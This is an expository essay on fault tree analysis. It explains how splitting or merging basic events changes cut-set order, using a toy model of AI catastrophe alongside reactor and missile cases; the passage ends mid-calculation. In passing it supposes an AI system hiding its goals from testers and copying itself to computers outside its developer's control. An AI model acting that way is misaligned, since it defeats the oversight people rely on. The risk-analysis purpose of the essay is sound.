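# How the choice of basic events changes cut-set order in AI risk models

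## Fault trees, basic events and the order of a cut set

Fault tree analysis is a method for working out how a disaster could happen. The analyst starts with the disaster, asks which events could directly cause it, asks the same of each of those events, and stops at events that seem to need no further explanation. The resulting diagram, the fault tree, shows which combinations of events would cause the disaster. Engineers developed the method for missiles and nuclear reactors, but its vocabulary also fits the dispute over how many separate things would have to go wrong before artificial intelligence caused a catastrophe.

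Some people answer that many things must go wrong. Others answer that one failure is enough. The two answers sound incompatible, but they can both be correct counts of the same danger. Suppose a company trains an AI system that ends up with a goal nobody intended, the company's tests miss the problem, the company releases the system anyway, and the staff who watch it fail to shut it down in time. That is four events. Another writer calls the same story "humans lose control of an AI system", and means by the phrase exactly the case in which all four things happen. That is one event. Neither writer has miscounted. Both describe the same course of history, with the same probability, and they differ only in how finely they cut it up. Going from the one event to the four is an AND split, which replaces an event with several that must all occur. (An OR split replaces an event with several, any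 of which is enough.)

### A small tree for AI catastrophe

The top event is the outcome that a fault tree explains, and it has to be specific. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, the manual of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, check that a top event states a "what" and a "when". Rausand (2005), in *Fault Tree Analysis*, adds a "where": a fire, in the process oxidation reactor, during normal operation. "AI catastrophe" fails this test as it stands. For the sake of an example, let the top event be "AI systems cause the deaths of at least a billion people before 2100", and suppose that it can come about in two ways:

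- Alignment fails, meaning that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, AND oversight fails, meaning that people do not notice or cannot stop it.
- A malicious actor gains control of the system.

The tree has three basic events: "alignment fails" (A), "oversight fails" (O) and "a malicious actor gains control of the system" (M). Each has causes of its own, and is basic only because the modeller did not break it down further. Engineers call this stopping point the limit of resolution.

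Gates connect the events. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all of its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of them does. In the usual notation a dot stands for AND and a plus sign for OR, so the whole tree fits on one line:

T = M + A·O

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) points out that a fault tree covers only the faults that the analyst considers realistic. The tree also leaves out every background condition, meaning anything the analyst takes as given and does not count as a failure. For this tree, one background condition is that somebody has built AI systems capable of such harm.

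A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event would leave a set that no longer causes the top event. In the AI tree, {M, A, O} is a cut set but not a minimal one, because M alone is enough. The minimal cut sets are {M} and {A, O}. The order of a minimal cut set is the number of basic events in it, so {M} has order 1 and {A, O} has order 2. Vesely and colleagues work through a tree of the same shape, in which two pumps send water to a reactor through one valve. The water stops if the valve fails closed or if both pumps fail.

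The way the modeller draws the diagram makes no difference to this count. Someone might think of the AI system as having two lines of defence and write T = (M + A)·(M + O), with an AND gate at the top, which at first sight suggests that two things must always go wrong. Multiplying out gives

T = M·M + M·O + A·M + A·O

M·M is M. The terms M·O and A·M are redundant because M alone already causes the top event (the law of absorption). This leaves M + A·O, the same tree as before. Andrews and Lunt, in *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, expect different engineers to draw different trees for the same failure, and note that trees with the same logic always yield the same minimal cut sets. The order of a minimal cut set therefore doesn't depend on how the tree is drawn. But this holds only for a fixed list of basic events, and choosing a different list can change the order.

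One can also ask what would have to go right. A minimal path set is a smallest set of basic events whose non-occurrence guarantees that the top event does not happen. NASA suggests that "minimal prevention sets" would be a more descriptive name. To find them, negate the equation for the tree, writing M′ for "M does not occur":

T′ = M′·(A′ + O′) = M′·A′ + M′·O′

The minimal path sets are therefore {M, A} and {M, O}. Safety requires keeping malicious actors out and either aligning the system or keeping oversight working. M appears in both sets because any event that is sufficient by itself for catastrophe must belong to every path set.

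Path sets help clear up a common confusion about whether a catastrophe needs every event or only one. If six events must all occur, there is one minimal cut set of order 6 and six path sets of one event each, because preventing any one event prevents the catastrophe. If any one of the six is enough, there are six cut sets of order 1 and one path set containing all six, because all six must be prevented. Someone who says that "everything has to go right" is describing the second case, and so agrees with someone who says that one failure is enough.

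### Why engineers care about order

Rausand lists order first among the things to examine once the cut sets are known, because order strongly affects a cut set's probability. If basic events are independent, the probability that all the events in a cut set occur is the product of their probabilities. When each event has probability 0.01, a first-order set has probability 0.01, a second-order set 0.0001, and a third-order set 0.000001. Each additional event makes the set a hundred times less likely, and differences between individual components rarely offset a factor that large.

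In a worked example from Vesely and colleagues, a pump fills a pressure tank, a pressure switch should stop the pump when the tank is full, and a timer should stop it if the switch does not. The tree for "the tank ruptures" has two first-order cut sets: a defect in the tank, and the sticking of the relay that feeds power to the pump. It also has three second-order sets, each of which pairs a failed pressure switch with one other failed part. The probability of failure is 3 in 100,000 for the relay and 5 in a million for the tank, while each second-order set has a probability between 3 and 10 in a billion. The relay accounts for 86% of the total risk, the tank for 14%, and the three second-order sets together for less than 0.1%. An engineer could have identified the two largest contributors from the cut-set orders alone, without these numbers.

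This is why some safety standards are rules about order. "No single component shall fail the system" means that the tree must have no first-order cut sets. It is also why analysts of large trees often compute only the first-, second- and perhaps third-order sets. Computing time rises steeply with size, and the sets they skip are usually negligible.

### Where order misleads

All of this depends on the events being rare and independent. Vesely and colleagues are careful to say that ranking cut sets by size "gives only a general indication of importance". How general depends on the probabilities, as a little multiplication shows for independent events that are all equally likely:

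| Probability of each event | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.000000000001 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.53 |

Order almost entirely determines which cut set is more probable in the top row, but it matters very little in the bottom row. Six events at 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.53, higher than that of a single event at 0.4. The two cut sets would be equally probable only if each of the six events fell to about 0.86. An analyst who followed the usual practice of skipping everything above the third order would discard the more probable cut set. Ruijters and Stoelinga, in *Fault Tree Analysis*, a survey of more than 150 papers, name both too few elements and elements that are too likely to fail as warning signs in a cut set.

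Engineers can often ignore the second sign because their components are reliable. Relays and valves have long service records, with failure probabilities far below 0.01. Nobody has such a record for "alignment fails" or "oversight fails", and a modeller could reasonably assign either a probability of 0.5 or higher. If both probabilities were 0.5 and the events were independent, the second-order set {A, O} would have probability 0.25. It would then be more likely than the first-order set {M} unless the probability of the malicious actor event was also at least 0.25.

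When events are rare, analysts estimate the probability of the top event by adding up the probabilities of the cut sets. Jahanian (2025) notes in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* that this sum can overestimate the risk, because it double-counts cases in which two cut sets occur together. The error is negligible for the pressure tank, but it can be large when events are likely. If two independent cut sets have probabilities of 0.53 and 0.4, the sum is 0.93, while the correct figure is 0.72.

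Assuming independence is the other weak point, and it usually makes the calculated probability too low. The probability that two events both occur always equals the probability of one times the probability of the other *given that the first has occurred*. If each 0.9 in the example above is a conditional probability of this kind, the answer of 0.53 holds whether or not the events are independent. If the modeller estimated each event in isolation, it may not hold. Jahanian shows that the only firm upper limit on a cut set's probability is the probability of its least likely event. Three events of probability 0.01 could therefore have a joint probability as high as 0.01, ten thousand times the figure that multiplication gives. As examples of one cause producing several failures, Vesely and colleagues mention an operator who miscalibrates all the sensors and a broken steam line that knocks out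 every instrument in a control panel. They warn that the true probabilities of cut sets of order 2 and above may be well above the calculated ones.

Sometimes a dependence of this kind changes the order itself. Rausand describes two fire pumps that run off one engine. "No water from pump 1" and "no water from pump 2" look like a second-order cut set, which is presumably why someone installed two pumps. But engine failure is a shared event, a basic event that lies inside two coarser events. Write P1 and P2 for faults in the pumps themselves and E for engine failure, and the algebra gives

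(P1 + E)·(P2 + E) = E + P1·P2

The tree now has a first-order cut set, {E}. If all three faults have probability 0.01, treating the two coarse events as independent gives a probability of about 0.0004 for no water. The correct figure is about 0.01, roughly 25 times higher. The small AI tree may have the same problem. A company rushing to release a system might neglect both aligning it and monitoring it. If the rush were enough to make both fail, the second-order cut set {A, O} would hide a first-order one.

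### From missile silos to reactors

H. A. Watson of Bell Telephone Laboratories, working with A. Mearns according to Ericson (1999), devised fault tree analysis around 1961 to study the launch controls of the Minuteman, an American nuclear missile. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, from 1963, credits the idea to a Bell report of September 1962 and sets out how the missile's contractors should apply it. The top event was an accidental launch, which the plan's worked example defines as at least the removal of the silo cover and the ignition of the first stage. The plan divides the causes into three branches: a false start of the launch sequence, a coincidence of random failures, and mixtures of the two. It notes that this division is "obviously not the only philosophy that could be used" and justifies it as convenient for bookkeeping. It also contains a proof that when branches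 sharing an event meet at an AND gate, multiplying their probabilities always underestimates the risk.

Nuclear power came next. In March 1972, as the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts, the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen proposed using fault trees to estimate the risk of a major reactor accident. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the Atomic Energy Commission, was persuaded but unsure whether anyone was ready for such a study. His doubts were justified. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study*, Thomas Wellock's short history of the report that Rasmussen's team published in 1975, describes fault trees as good at exposing unexpected weaknesses in a reactor. Estimating realistic odds for a kind of accident that had never occurred was harder, because it required plenty of data and engineers with enough imagination to think of the sequences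 that mattered. The structure of the team's analysis held up better than its numbers. An outside review praised the methods but called some of the calculations "indefensible". In 1979, the accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor through a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which the report had identified as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown.

People who reason about AI catastrophe also have few data and are studying an accident that has never happened, so they too may be tempted to rely on structure. The number in a claim such as "It would take six separate failures" depends on the modeller's list of basic events, and another modeller could have chosen a list of two or twenty. The claim can still seem solid, even when nobody can put a probability on any of the six. We therefore need to separate claims about order that still hold when the list changes,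 and so describe the world, from those that describe only the model.

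## How splitting and merging events changes order

A modeller turns one list of basic events into another by splitting some events and merging others. A split is correct if the new events combine to give the old event in exactly the cases where it would have occurred. A merge is correct if reversing it gives a correct split. Correct splits and merges can produce many lists, so the same danger can have many correct orders. The small AI tree T = M + A·O shows how, where M is a malicious actor gaining control of an AI system, A is a failure of alignment and O is a failure of oversight.

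### The basic moves

Oversight fails, by definition, if people do not notice what the system is doing or cannot stop it. The "or" suggests an OR split. Write u for "nobody notices" and s for "people notice but cannot stop the system". Then O = u + s, and

T = M + A·(u + s) = M + A·u + A·s

The tree now has three minimal cut sets instead of two. {M} still has order 1, and {A, u} and {A, s} have order 2, as {A, O} did. Splitting an event into n parts joined by an OR gate replaces each cut set containing that event with n cut sets of the same order.

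Now suppose that alignment fails only if training gives the system an unintended goal (g) and the developers do not correct that goal in time (c). This is an AND split, A = g·c, and the tree becomes

T = M + g·c·O

The second cut set has risen from order 2 to order 3. Splitting an event into n parts joined by an AND gate raises the order of every cut set containing that event by n − 1 and doesn't change the order of the others. Remenyte and Andrews (2006), in *Qualitative analysis of complex modularized fault trees using binary decision diagrams*, describe these two effects as the key to a standard computer method for finding cut sets, in which AND gates make the sets longer and OR gates make more of them.

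The modeller can also split the malicious actor event, M, because it requires both an attempt to take control of the system and a failure of the system's security to stop it. After that split, the tree has no first-order cut sets left. It would then satisfy a safety standard that forbids single failures, although nobody has made anything safer.

The probabilities of the parts must change with the order so that such a split leaves the overall estimate the same. A modeller can split an event with probability 0.01 into two independent parts with probability 0.1 each, or into six with probability of about 0.46 each. Splitting it into six parts and giving each 0.1 lowers the estimate to one in a million, which is a new claim about the world and needs its own evidence.

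Merging events reverses the effect of splitting them. If L stands for "alignment and oversight both fail", then T = M + L, and both cut sets have order 1. Merging n members of a cut set into one event lowers its order by n − 1, so merging the whole set reduces it to order 1.

Some splits mix AND with OR. Suppose that three reviewers examine the system's behaviour, that the company acts only if at least two of them raise an alarm, and that oversight fails exactly when it does not act. Oversight then fails if at least two of the three reviews miss the problem:

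O = r₁·r₂ + r₁·r₃ + r₂·r₃

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ mean that the first, second and third reviews miss the problem. The cut set {A, O} becomes three cut sets of order 3, such as {A, r₁, r₂}. The result depends heavily on the company's rule for acting on alarms. The next table shows this for three independent reviews that each miss the problem with probability 0.1.

| Oversight fails if | Increase in order | Cut sets replacing {A, O} | Probability of O |
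|---|---|---|---|
| any review misses the problem | 0 | 3 | 0.271 |
| at least two reviews miss it | 1 | 3 | 0.028 |
| all three miss it | 2 | 1 | 0.001 |

Ruijters and Stoelinga get the same 0.028 for a computer that fails if at least two of its three memory units fail. All three companies employ three reviewers, so you could not tell the order by counting the safeguards. If k failures out of N are enough, the order rises by k − 1 and the number of cut sets is multiplied by the number of ways to choose k things from N. If five out of nine reviews had to miss the problem, {A, O} would become 126 cut sets of order 6.

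### Which groups a modeller can merge

A modeller can reverse the review split by merging all three reviews back into O, but cannot merge just the first two into a single event. If the third review misses the problem, oversight fails when at least one of the first two also misses it, but if the third catches it, oversight fails only when both of the others miss it. The rest of the tree therefore depends on whether none, one or both of the first two reviews failed, and a single event, which either occurs or does not, cannot represent all three cases.

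A group of events that can be merged safely is a module, meaning that it affects the rest of the tree only through one combined event. *Approximations to System Reliability Using a Modular Decomposition* (Bodin, 1967) quotes Z. W. Birnbaum and J. D. Esary's 1965 definition of a module as an assembly of components that "can itself be treated as a component of the system". *Modular Decomposition of Boolean Functions* (Bioch, 2002) lists some of the names under which researchers in other fields rediscovered the concept, including "committees" and "clumps".

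To test whether a group is a module, we take any two minimal cut sets that both contain members of the group, and combine the group's members from the first with everything else from the second. The group is a module if the result is always a minimal cut set. Butterworth (1971), in *A Set Theoretic Treatment of Coherent Systems*, proves this for path sets and extends it to cut sets. The first two reviews fail the test because combining {r₁, r₂} and {r₁, r₃} in this way gives {r₁, r₂, r₃}, which is not minimal when any two reviews are enough. Butterworth notes that the same is true whenever the rule is "at least k out of N" and k is neither 1 nor N, so no group can merge except the complete set.

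Butterworth finds that every group of events is a module when all the events must occur or when any one of them is enough. A claim that "six things must all go wrong" therefore has 203 correct trees, one for each way of sorting the six events into groups. One of these trees has order 1, 90 have order 3, and one has order 6, and nothing in the algebra favours the tree with order 6.

Modules also make it possible to work out the new orders without redrawing the tree. Suppose that a cut set in the coarse tree contains k modules, that no two of them share an event, and that the minimal cut sets inside module i have orders from aᵢ to bᵢ. To expand the coarse cut set, choose one cut set from inside each module and put them together, in every possible combination. Since the modules have no events in common, the orders simply add up:

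a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ ≤ order of an expanded cut set ≤ b₁ + b₂ + … + bₖ

The number of expanded cut sets is the product of the numbers of cut sets inside the modules. One of Bioch's examples is (1·2 + 2·3)·(4·5 + 6), where the numbers label basic events. The coarse tree has one cut set of order 2, made up of the two bracketed events. The first bracket has two cut sets of order 2, and the second has one of order 2 and one of order 1. By the rule, there should be 2 × 2 = 4 expanded sets, with orders between 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 4. Multiplying out gives {1, 2, 6} and {2, 3, 6}, which have order 3, and {1, 2, 4, 5} and {2, 3, 4, 5}, which have order 4.

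Cut sets of equal order in a coarse tree can have different orders once the modeller expands their events. Remenyte and Andrews describe a tree whose coarsest version has two first-order cut sets. One expands into two first-order sets, {a} and {b}. The other expands into four sets of order 3, each containing c, d and one of e, f, g and h. An analyst who kept only cut sets of order 2 or lower would retain both causes in the coarse tree but lose the second in the fine tree. How much that matters depends on the probabilities. If a and b had probability 0.01 each and the other six events 0.5 each, all independent, the analyst would calculate a probability of disaster of 0.02 from the shortened list, when the correct figure was 0.25.

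### When finer detail lowers the order

Every split so far has left the order unchanged or raised it. But when two coarse events share a cause, splitting them can lower the order and make a catastrophe look easier to bring about. The two fire pumps, for example, run off one engine, so a single engine failure stops both.

Let x be a rush to release the system that is bad enough to make both alignment and oversight fail. Let a be a failure of alignment for any other reason, and b a failure of oversight for any other reason. Then A = x + a and O = x + b. Each of these is an OR split, which by itself would leave the order unchanged. Together they give

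A·O = (x + a)·(x + b) = x + a·b

by the same steps that reduced (M + A)·(M + O) to M + A·O. The coarse tree had one cut set here, of order 2. The fine tree has two, {x} of order 1 and {a, b} of order 2.

Stopping at the coarse level risks underestimating the probability that A and O both occur. Suppose x, a and b are independent, with probability 0.01 for x and 0.1 each for a and b. Then A and O each have probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.109. Multiplying them as if they were independent gives 0.0119, but the correct probability of x + a·b is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199, about two-thirds higher. The gap widens as the separate causes become rarer. If a and b each have probability 0.001, multiplying gives about 0.00012, but the correct probability is about 0.01, more than 80 times as high. In the limiting case that Ruijters and Stoelinga describe, both inputs of an AND gate are the same event. If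 that event has probability 0.1, so does the gate's output, but multiplying gives 0.01.

Both trees are logically correct. This route to catastrophe requires alignment and oversight to fail, and a single rush is enough to make both fail. The mistake is treating A and O as independent when they share the event x. *Fault tree reliability analysis via squarefree polynomials* (2023) notes that ordinary modular composition does not allow the parts to share anything, so A and O cannot be treated as separate modules. A modeller can keep the coarse events by multiplying the probability of A by the probability of O *given A* (0.183 in the first example) instead of the unconditional probability of O (0.109).

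The rule for adding orders also needs a correction when modules share events. An expanded cut set must still contain a complete cut set for each coarse event, so its order cannot be lower than the largest of the aᵢ. But it can now be as low as that, instead of the sum. If six coarse events must all occur and x is enough to cause each of them, the order drops from 6 to 1:

(x + a₁)·(x + a₂)·…·(x + a₆) = x + a₁·a₂·…·a₆

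Sharing can also make prevention easier. Suppose either of two routes is enough to cause a catastrophe. In the coarse tree, each route is a first-order cut set and the only minimal path set contains both, so safety seems to require blocking two things. But if both routes depend on the AI system copying itself to computers outside its developer's control, and x is now that event, the fine tree is x·a + x·b = x·(a + b). Preventing x blocks both routes, so {x} is a minimal path set. A shared event can therefore defeat several safeguards at once if the gate above it is an AND gate, or allow several threats to be stopped by preventing one event if it is an OR gate.

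### Splits that add only words

In the examples above, each new event described something more specific that might happen to an AI system. The algebra doesn't require this. For any event B whatsoever,

A = (A + B)·(A + B′)

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives A·A + A·B′ + B·A + B·B′. The first term is A, the next two are cases of A, and the last is impossible, so the expression reduces to A. Vesely and colleagues prove an identity of this form as an exercise and remark that the extra events are "completely redundant".

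Let B be "a coin lands heads". The identity then replaces "alignment fails" with two events that must both occur: "alignment fails or the coin lands heads" and "alignment fails or the coin lands tails". The coin always makes one of them true, but both are true only if alignment fails. If the modeller treats these as basic events, the order rises by one. A second coin would allow four statements, one for each way the two coins can land, and raise the order by three instead of one. Adding more coins can raise the order without limit.

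A modeller can detect the trick by calculating the probabilities correctly. Suppose A has probability 0.1 and the coin is fair and independent of A. Each statement then has probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.30, three times the probability of A. The correct calculation multiplies 0.55 by the probability of the second statement given the first, which is 0.1/0.55, or 0.182. The product is 0.1, the original probability of A.

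Multiplying the two probabilities gives the wrong answer because the two statements cannot both be false. If the events were logically independent, all four combinations of occurring and not occurring would be possible. Assuming independence gives the impossible combination a probability of 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20. The assumption makes the estimate too high here, whereas it made the estimate too low in the example of the rush.

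The same split is harder to spot in ordinary language than in the coin example, which no modeller would put in a fault tree. Suppose A is "the system pursues goals that its developers did not intend". A modeller might replace A with two premises, "the system pursues goals" and "if the system pursues goals, its developers did not intend them". The logical form is the same as before, with B as "the system pursues goals, and its developers intended them". Again the two premises cannot both be false, at least if an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false.

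Suppose the system pursues goals with probability 0.5 and A has probability 0.1. On that reading, the second premise has probability 0.6, because it is true in the half of cases with no goals and in the further tenth where alignment fails. Simply multiplying 0.5 by 0.6 gives 0.3, which is too high. The probability of unintended goals *given* that the system pursues goals is 0.2, and 0.5 × 0.2 gives the correct 0.1. A premise chain, which is an argument whose premises are each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, uses this conditional probability. Its arithmetic is therefore sound even when its premises split an event only in words, although each added premise still raises its order.

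An engineer could reasonably reject the coin because its landing heads does nothing to cause an alignment failure. Vesely and colleagues treat the inputs of an AND gate as causes of its output, and the inputs of an OR gate as more specific restatements of it. But this objection relies on a view about causes, which is not part of the algebra.

### What a correct split or merge preserves

After a correct split or merge, the top event still occurs in the same cases as before. Its probability also stays the same, as long as the modeller's probabilities for the new events, including any dependence between them, are consistent with the old ones. This is easy to arrange when the basic events are independent and no two modules share any of them. *Computing system signatures through reliability functions* (2012) notes that, in that case, the formula that combines the modules logically also combines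 their probabilities. The modeller can calculate each module's probability separately and put the result into the coarse tree.

This table shows how much can vary while these two things stay fixed. It assumes that M, A and O are independent, with probabilities 0.02, 0.1 and 0.2, so the top event has probability 0.0396 in every row.

| Version of the tree | Number of minimal cut sets | Their orders |
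|---|---|---|
| Everything merged into one event | 1 | 1 |
| A and O merged | 2 | 1, 1 |
| M + A·O | 2 | 1, 2 |
| O split by OR into two parts | 3 | 1, 2, 2 |
| A split by AND into two parts | 2 | 1, 3 |
| O split into "two of three reviews miss it" | 4 | 1, 3, 3, 3 |
| M and A each split by AND into two parts | 2 | 2, 3 |

Splitting events also changes path sets, but with the roles of AND and OR reversed. The original tree has the minimal path sets {M, A} and {M, O}. Splitting A by AND into g and c adds a path set, because preventing either g or c prevents A. Splitting A by OR makes one path set larger, because preventing A now requires preventing both parts. A long list of things that "have to go right" may therefore result only from repeated OR splits.

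The guarantee covers the exact probability but not every approximation of it. Bodin studied an approximation that treats each cut set as if it had its own separate copies of the basic events, which gives an upper limit on the probability of failure. In one of his examples, a system has ten components, divided into two modules of five. When each component fails with probability 0.5, the system fails with probability 0.25. The approximation gives 0.32 when applied to each module and then to the whole, and 0.44 when applied directly to all ten components. When each component fails with probability 0.01, the three figures agree to eight decimal places. Bodin proves that working module by module never gives a worse estimate. When events are likely, an analyst who uses this approximation can therefore get a different answer just by changing the level of detail.

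Splitting an event can change how events rank by importance, even when every calculation is exact. One common measure of importance is how much the probability of the top event changes when an event goes from impossible to certain. In the tree M + A·O, with the probabilities above, this change is 0.196 for A and 0.098 for O, so alignment appears to matter twice as much as oversight. If we split A into two independent events joined by AND, g with probability 0.25 and c with probability 0.4, the measure is 0.078 for g and 0.049 for c. Oversight, still at 0.098, now ranks above both.

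Another measure is how far the probability of the top event would fall if a given basic event were made impossible. On this measure M, A and O tie at 0.0196, and the AND split makes no difference, because preventing either g or c achieves as much as preventing A. If A is instead split into two equally likely independent alternatives, joined by OR, preventing one of them lowers the probability by only about 0.0095, so each alternative ranks below M and O. Neither split changes the probability of the top event, but an AND split can move the parts of "alignment fails" from ahead of oversight to behind it on the previous measure, and an OR split can break a tie on this one.

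## How reliability engineers choose the level of detail

Many levels of detail are algebraically correct, but an engineer assessing a reactor has to pick one. Engineers mostly choose based on what the analysis is for, what data they have, and how much time they have. They also try to keep this choice separate from the choice of how much of the world to include in the analysis.

### Two kinds of boundary

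Vesely and colleagues use a telephone to explain the difference between a system's external boundary and its limit of resolution. The external boundary determines how much belongs to the system: the telephone on the desk, the line to the wall, or the whole national network. Someone who can't hear the bell from a distant room can use a narrow boundary, while someone who hears static on the line needs a much wider one. The limit of resolution determines how finely to divide the system, whether into earpiece and cord, into screws, or even into atoms, which would be absurd.

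The goal of the analysis and the available data both help set the limit of detail. A study of the reliability of television sets, for example, need not consider what happens at the microscopic level. An analyst who wants to calculate a probability should stop at component failures for which data are obtainable. The analyst assumes no knowledge of what happens below the limit and ignores any interactions there, so the tree omits shared causes that operate at that level. Vesely and colleagues prefer that analysts fix both boundaries before they start. They accept that an analyst may have to move one later, for instance when the available drawings are less detailed than expected, and they ask analysts to state both clearly in the final report.

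They warn that events just outside the external boundary can dominate once the system inside it is improved. Suppose that events inside the boundary have probabilities of about 1 in 1,000, and events just outside it have probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. If the engineer duplicates the parts inside, so that two must fail together, the calculated probability of failure drops to 1 in a million. The outside events now dominate, so the system is about a hundred times more likely to fail than the engineer believes. A calculated probability such as 10⁻¹⁶ means only that the system will fail in some way that the analyst did not consider. In another of their examples, hardware faults make a system unavailable with a probability of 1 in a million per month, but a five-minute maintenance check every month makes it unavailable for slightly more than one ten-thousandth of the time.

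Duplicating the parts raised the cut-set order from 1 to 2, while the omitted event was a first-order cut set missing from the tree. The two boundaries need separate treatment because a correct split never changes the probability of the top event, but moving the external boundary outwards can, since it adds cut sets. For example, let W be the event that a government deliberately uses its own AI systems to kill on a huge scale. Adding W to the small AI tree, T = M + A·O, gives T = M + A·O + W, which is a larger danger. Someone who divides A·O, the joint failure of alignment and oversight, into six unlikely steps and estimates its probability at one in a million still has to ask whether W, or some other omitted route, is more likely than that.

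NASA's 2002 handbook, with Vesely as lead author, updates the 1981 one and also has separate sections on the boundaries of the analysis and on how deep a tree should go. According to its foreword, looking only for conspicuous failures is not enough, because several likely and almost harmless events can combine into a disaster. NASA considers such combinations often more damaging to safety than a single rare mishap. They correspond to high-order cut sets made of likely events.

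### When an event is too coarse

Some events are so coarse that any tree using them will be wrong. Vesely and colleagues consider two amplifiers connected in parallel, each with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. If the system fails only when both amplifiers fail, and they fail independently, its failure probability is 1 in a million. A cruder method, the parts count, assumes that any component failure makes the system fail, so every cut set has order 1. It adds the two probabilities and gets 2 in 1,000.

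Vesely and colleagues then look at how amplifiers fail. About 90% of failures are open circuits, which do no harm while the other amplifier works. Another 5% are short circuits, and a short circuit in either amplifier brings down the system. The remaining 5% are 28 rarer kinds of fault, which they cautiously assume also bring down the system. The probability that a single fault brings down the system is then 2 in 10,000, which is 200 times the first estimate and a tenth of the second.

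The more detailed analysis lowered the order of the main cut sets from 2 to 1, but the first tree was wrong. "The amplifier fails" covers faults with different consequences, so no tree built only from that event and the same event for the other amplifier can be correct. "Alignment fails" may have the same problem, because it covers both a system that misreads its instructions and one that hides its goals from its testers, and the second might defeat oversight without any further failure. Modellers have to split an event when its versions affect the rest of the tree differently, whatever data are available.

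### Six models of one reactor

The nearest thing to a controlled experiment on level of detail is DIGMAP, which ran from 2017 to 2021 under the intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency. Six organisations each built a fault tree model of the same fictional, simplified reactor (Porthin, Shin and colleagues, 2023, *International case study comparing PSA modeling approaches for nuclear digital I&C*). In the accident they studied, the reactor loses its main supply of water, and a digital protection system should then shut the reactor down and start the backup cooling. The top event is damage to the reactor core.

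The protection system has four divisions, each with two subsystems. In each subsystem, one unit compares measurements with safe limits and another counts the votes from all four divisions. Two votes are normally enough to trigger action. Every team received the same failure rates and the same model of the pumps and valves, so that only their models of the protection system would differ.

The French electricity company EDF merged all failures that had the same overall effect. Teams from South Korea (KAERI), the Netherlands (NRG) and Czechia (ÚJV) used the most detail, with separate events for the hardware, operating software and application software of each module. The Finnish and German teams, VTT and GRS, used an intermediate level of detail. In the following table, the protection system column is the core damage figure minus 5.08, which the shared mechanical model contributes in every case.

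| Team | Basic events | Core damage per 100,000 reactor-years | Part due to the protection system | Failures of the shutdown signal per 10,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDF | 64 | 6.33 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| VTT | 72 | 6.32 | 1.24 | 2.37 |
| GRS | 460 | 6.68 | 1.60 | 3.21 |
| KAERI | 2,664 | 6.28 | 1.20 | 2.38 |
| NRG | 5,546 | 7.78 | 2.70 | 5.40 |
| ÚJV | 5,857 | 7.30 | 2.22 | 4.50 |

The largest model has more than 90 times as many events as the smallest, yet the highest core damage figure is only 1.24 times the lowest. The level of detail does not explain even this small difference, since the lowest and highest figures both come from detailed models, and EDF's model with 64 events gives almost the same figure as KAERI's with 2,664. Porthin and colleagues conclude that if the modelling is correct and the assumptions are the same, the level of detail is a matter of the analyst's preference.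 EDF wanted short, readable lists of cut sets and a model it could use early in a design. ÚJV wanted an event for every component, because Czech plants use such models to decide what to do when a particular component is out of service. Building the simple models took no less understanding of the system, since the analyst had to know which failures could safely be merged.

The factor of 1.24 overstates the teams' agreement, because most of each total came from a mechanical model they all shared. The parts due to the protection system differ by a factor of 2.25. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Digital I&C PSA* (2024), the full report of the study, traces these differences to particular modelling choices. Once the group had corrected for them, all six totals lay between 6.28 and 6.29. This shows that the teams understood why they had disagreed, but it is weaker evidence than six independent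 predictions that matched from the start. While comparing their models, the teams also found mistakes, such as confusing rates per hour with rates per day, and fixed them before publishing their results.

### One failure at several orders

The models' cut sets differ far more than their totals. In EDF's model, nearly all of the protection system's part of the risk comes from a single second-order cut set, which combines the loss of the main water supply with the loss of the entire protection system. Ten cut sets account for almost all of the core damage figure in the EDF and GRS models. It takes about 25 to reach 99% of the figure in the NRG, ÚJV and VTT models, and many more in KAERI's.

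Porthin and colleagues examine how several models represent one failure. Each of the eight units that compare measurements with limits contains a processor, and the protection system fails if at least three of the four processors in each subsystem stop working. The next table shows how four teams modeled the common-cause failure of these processors, counting only the first 100 cut sets for failure of the shutdown signal.

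| Team | Representation | Order | Probability per million demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDF | part of one event, "protection system lost" | 1 | 7.08 |
| VTT | one event of its own | 1 | 7.88 |
| KAERI | 11 cut sets | 1 | 4.65 |
| NRG | 26 cut sets | 2 or 3 | 6.75 |

For the case in which all eight processors fail together, KAERI and NRG calculate the same probability, 1.51 in a million, but KAERI's cut set has order 1 and NRG's has order 2. The second event in NRG's cut set is the proportion of processor faults that only a full test, carried out every six months, can detect, rather than a second fault. NRG entered such proportions as basic events. It also added events with a probability of one to mark when the voting rule has changed. Each marker raises the order of a cut set by one without affecting its probability. This resembles the trick with the coin, but NRG had a legitimate bookkeeping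 reason for it.

Splitting a failure into many cut sets can remove it from the comparison. KAERI divided the failure of the power supply racks into so many cut sets that none ranked in the first 100, so its apparent contribution was zero. VTT kept the same failure in larger pieces and put its contribution at 0.39 in a million.

A modeller who counted broken processors instead of common causes would get another order again. At least three of the four must fail in each subsystem, so the smallest fatal combinations contain six processors, and there are 4 × 4 = 16 of them. A processor in this study fails about twice per million hours, and a tenth of those faults stay hidden until the next full test. With 4,380 hours between tests, each processor has such a hidden fault about 0.00044 of the time. If the processors failed independently, the probability of losing six in the required pattern would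 be about

16 × 0.00044⁶ ≈ 10⁻¹⁹

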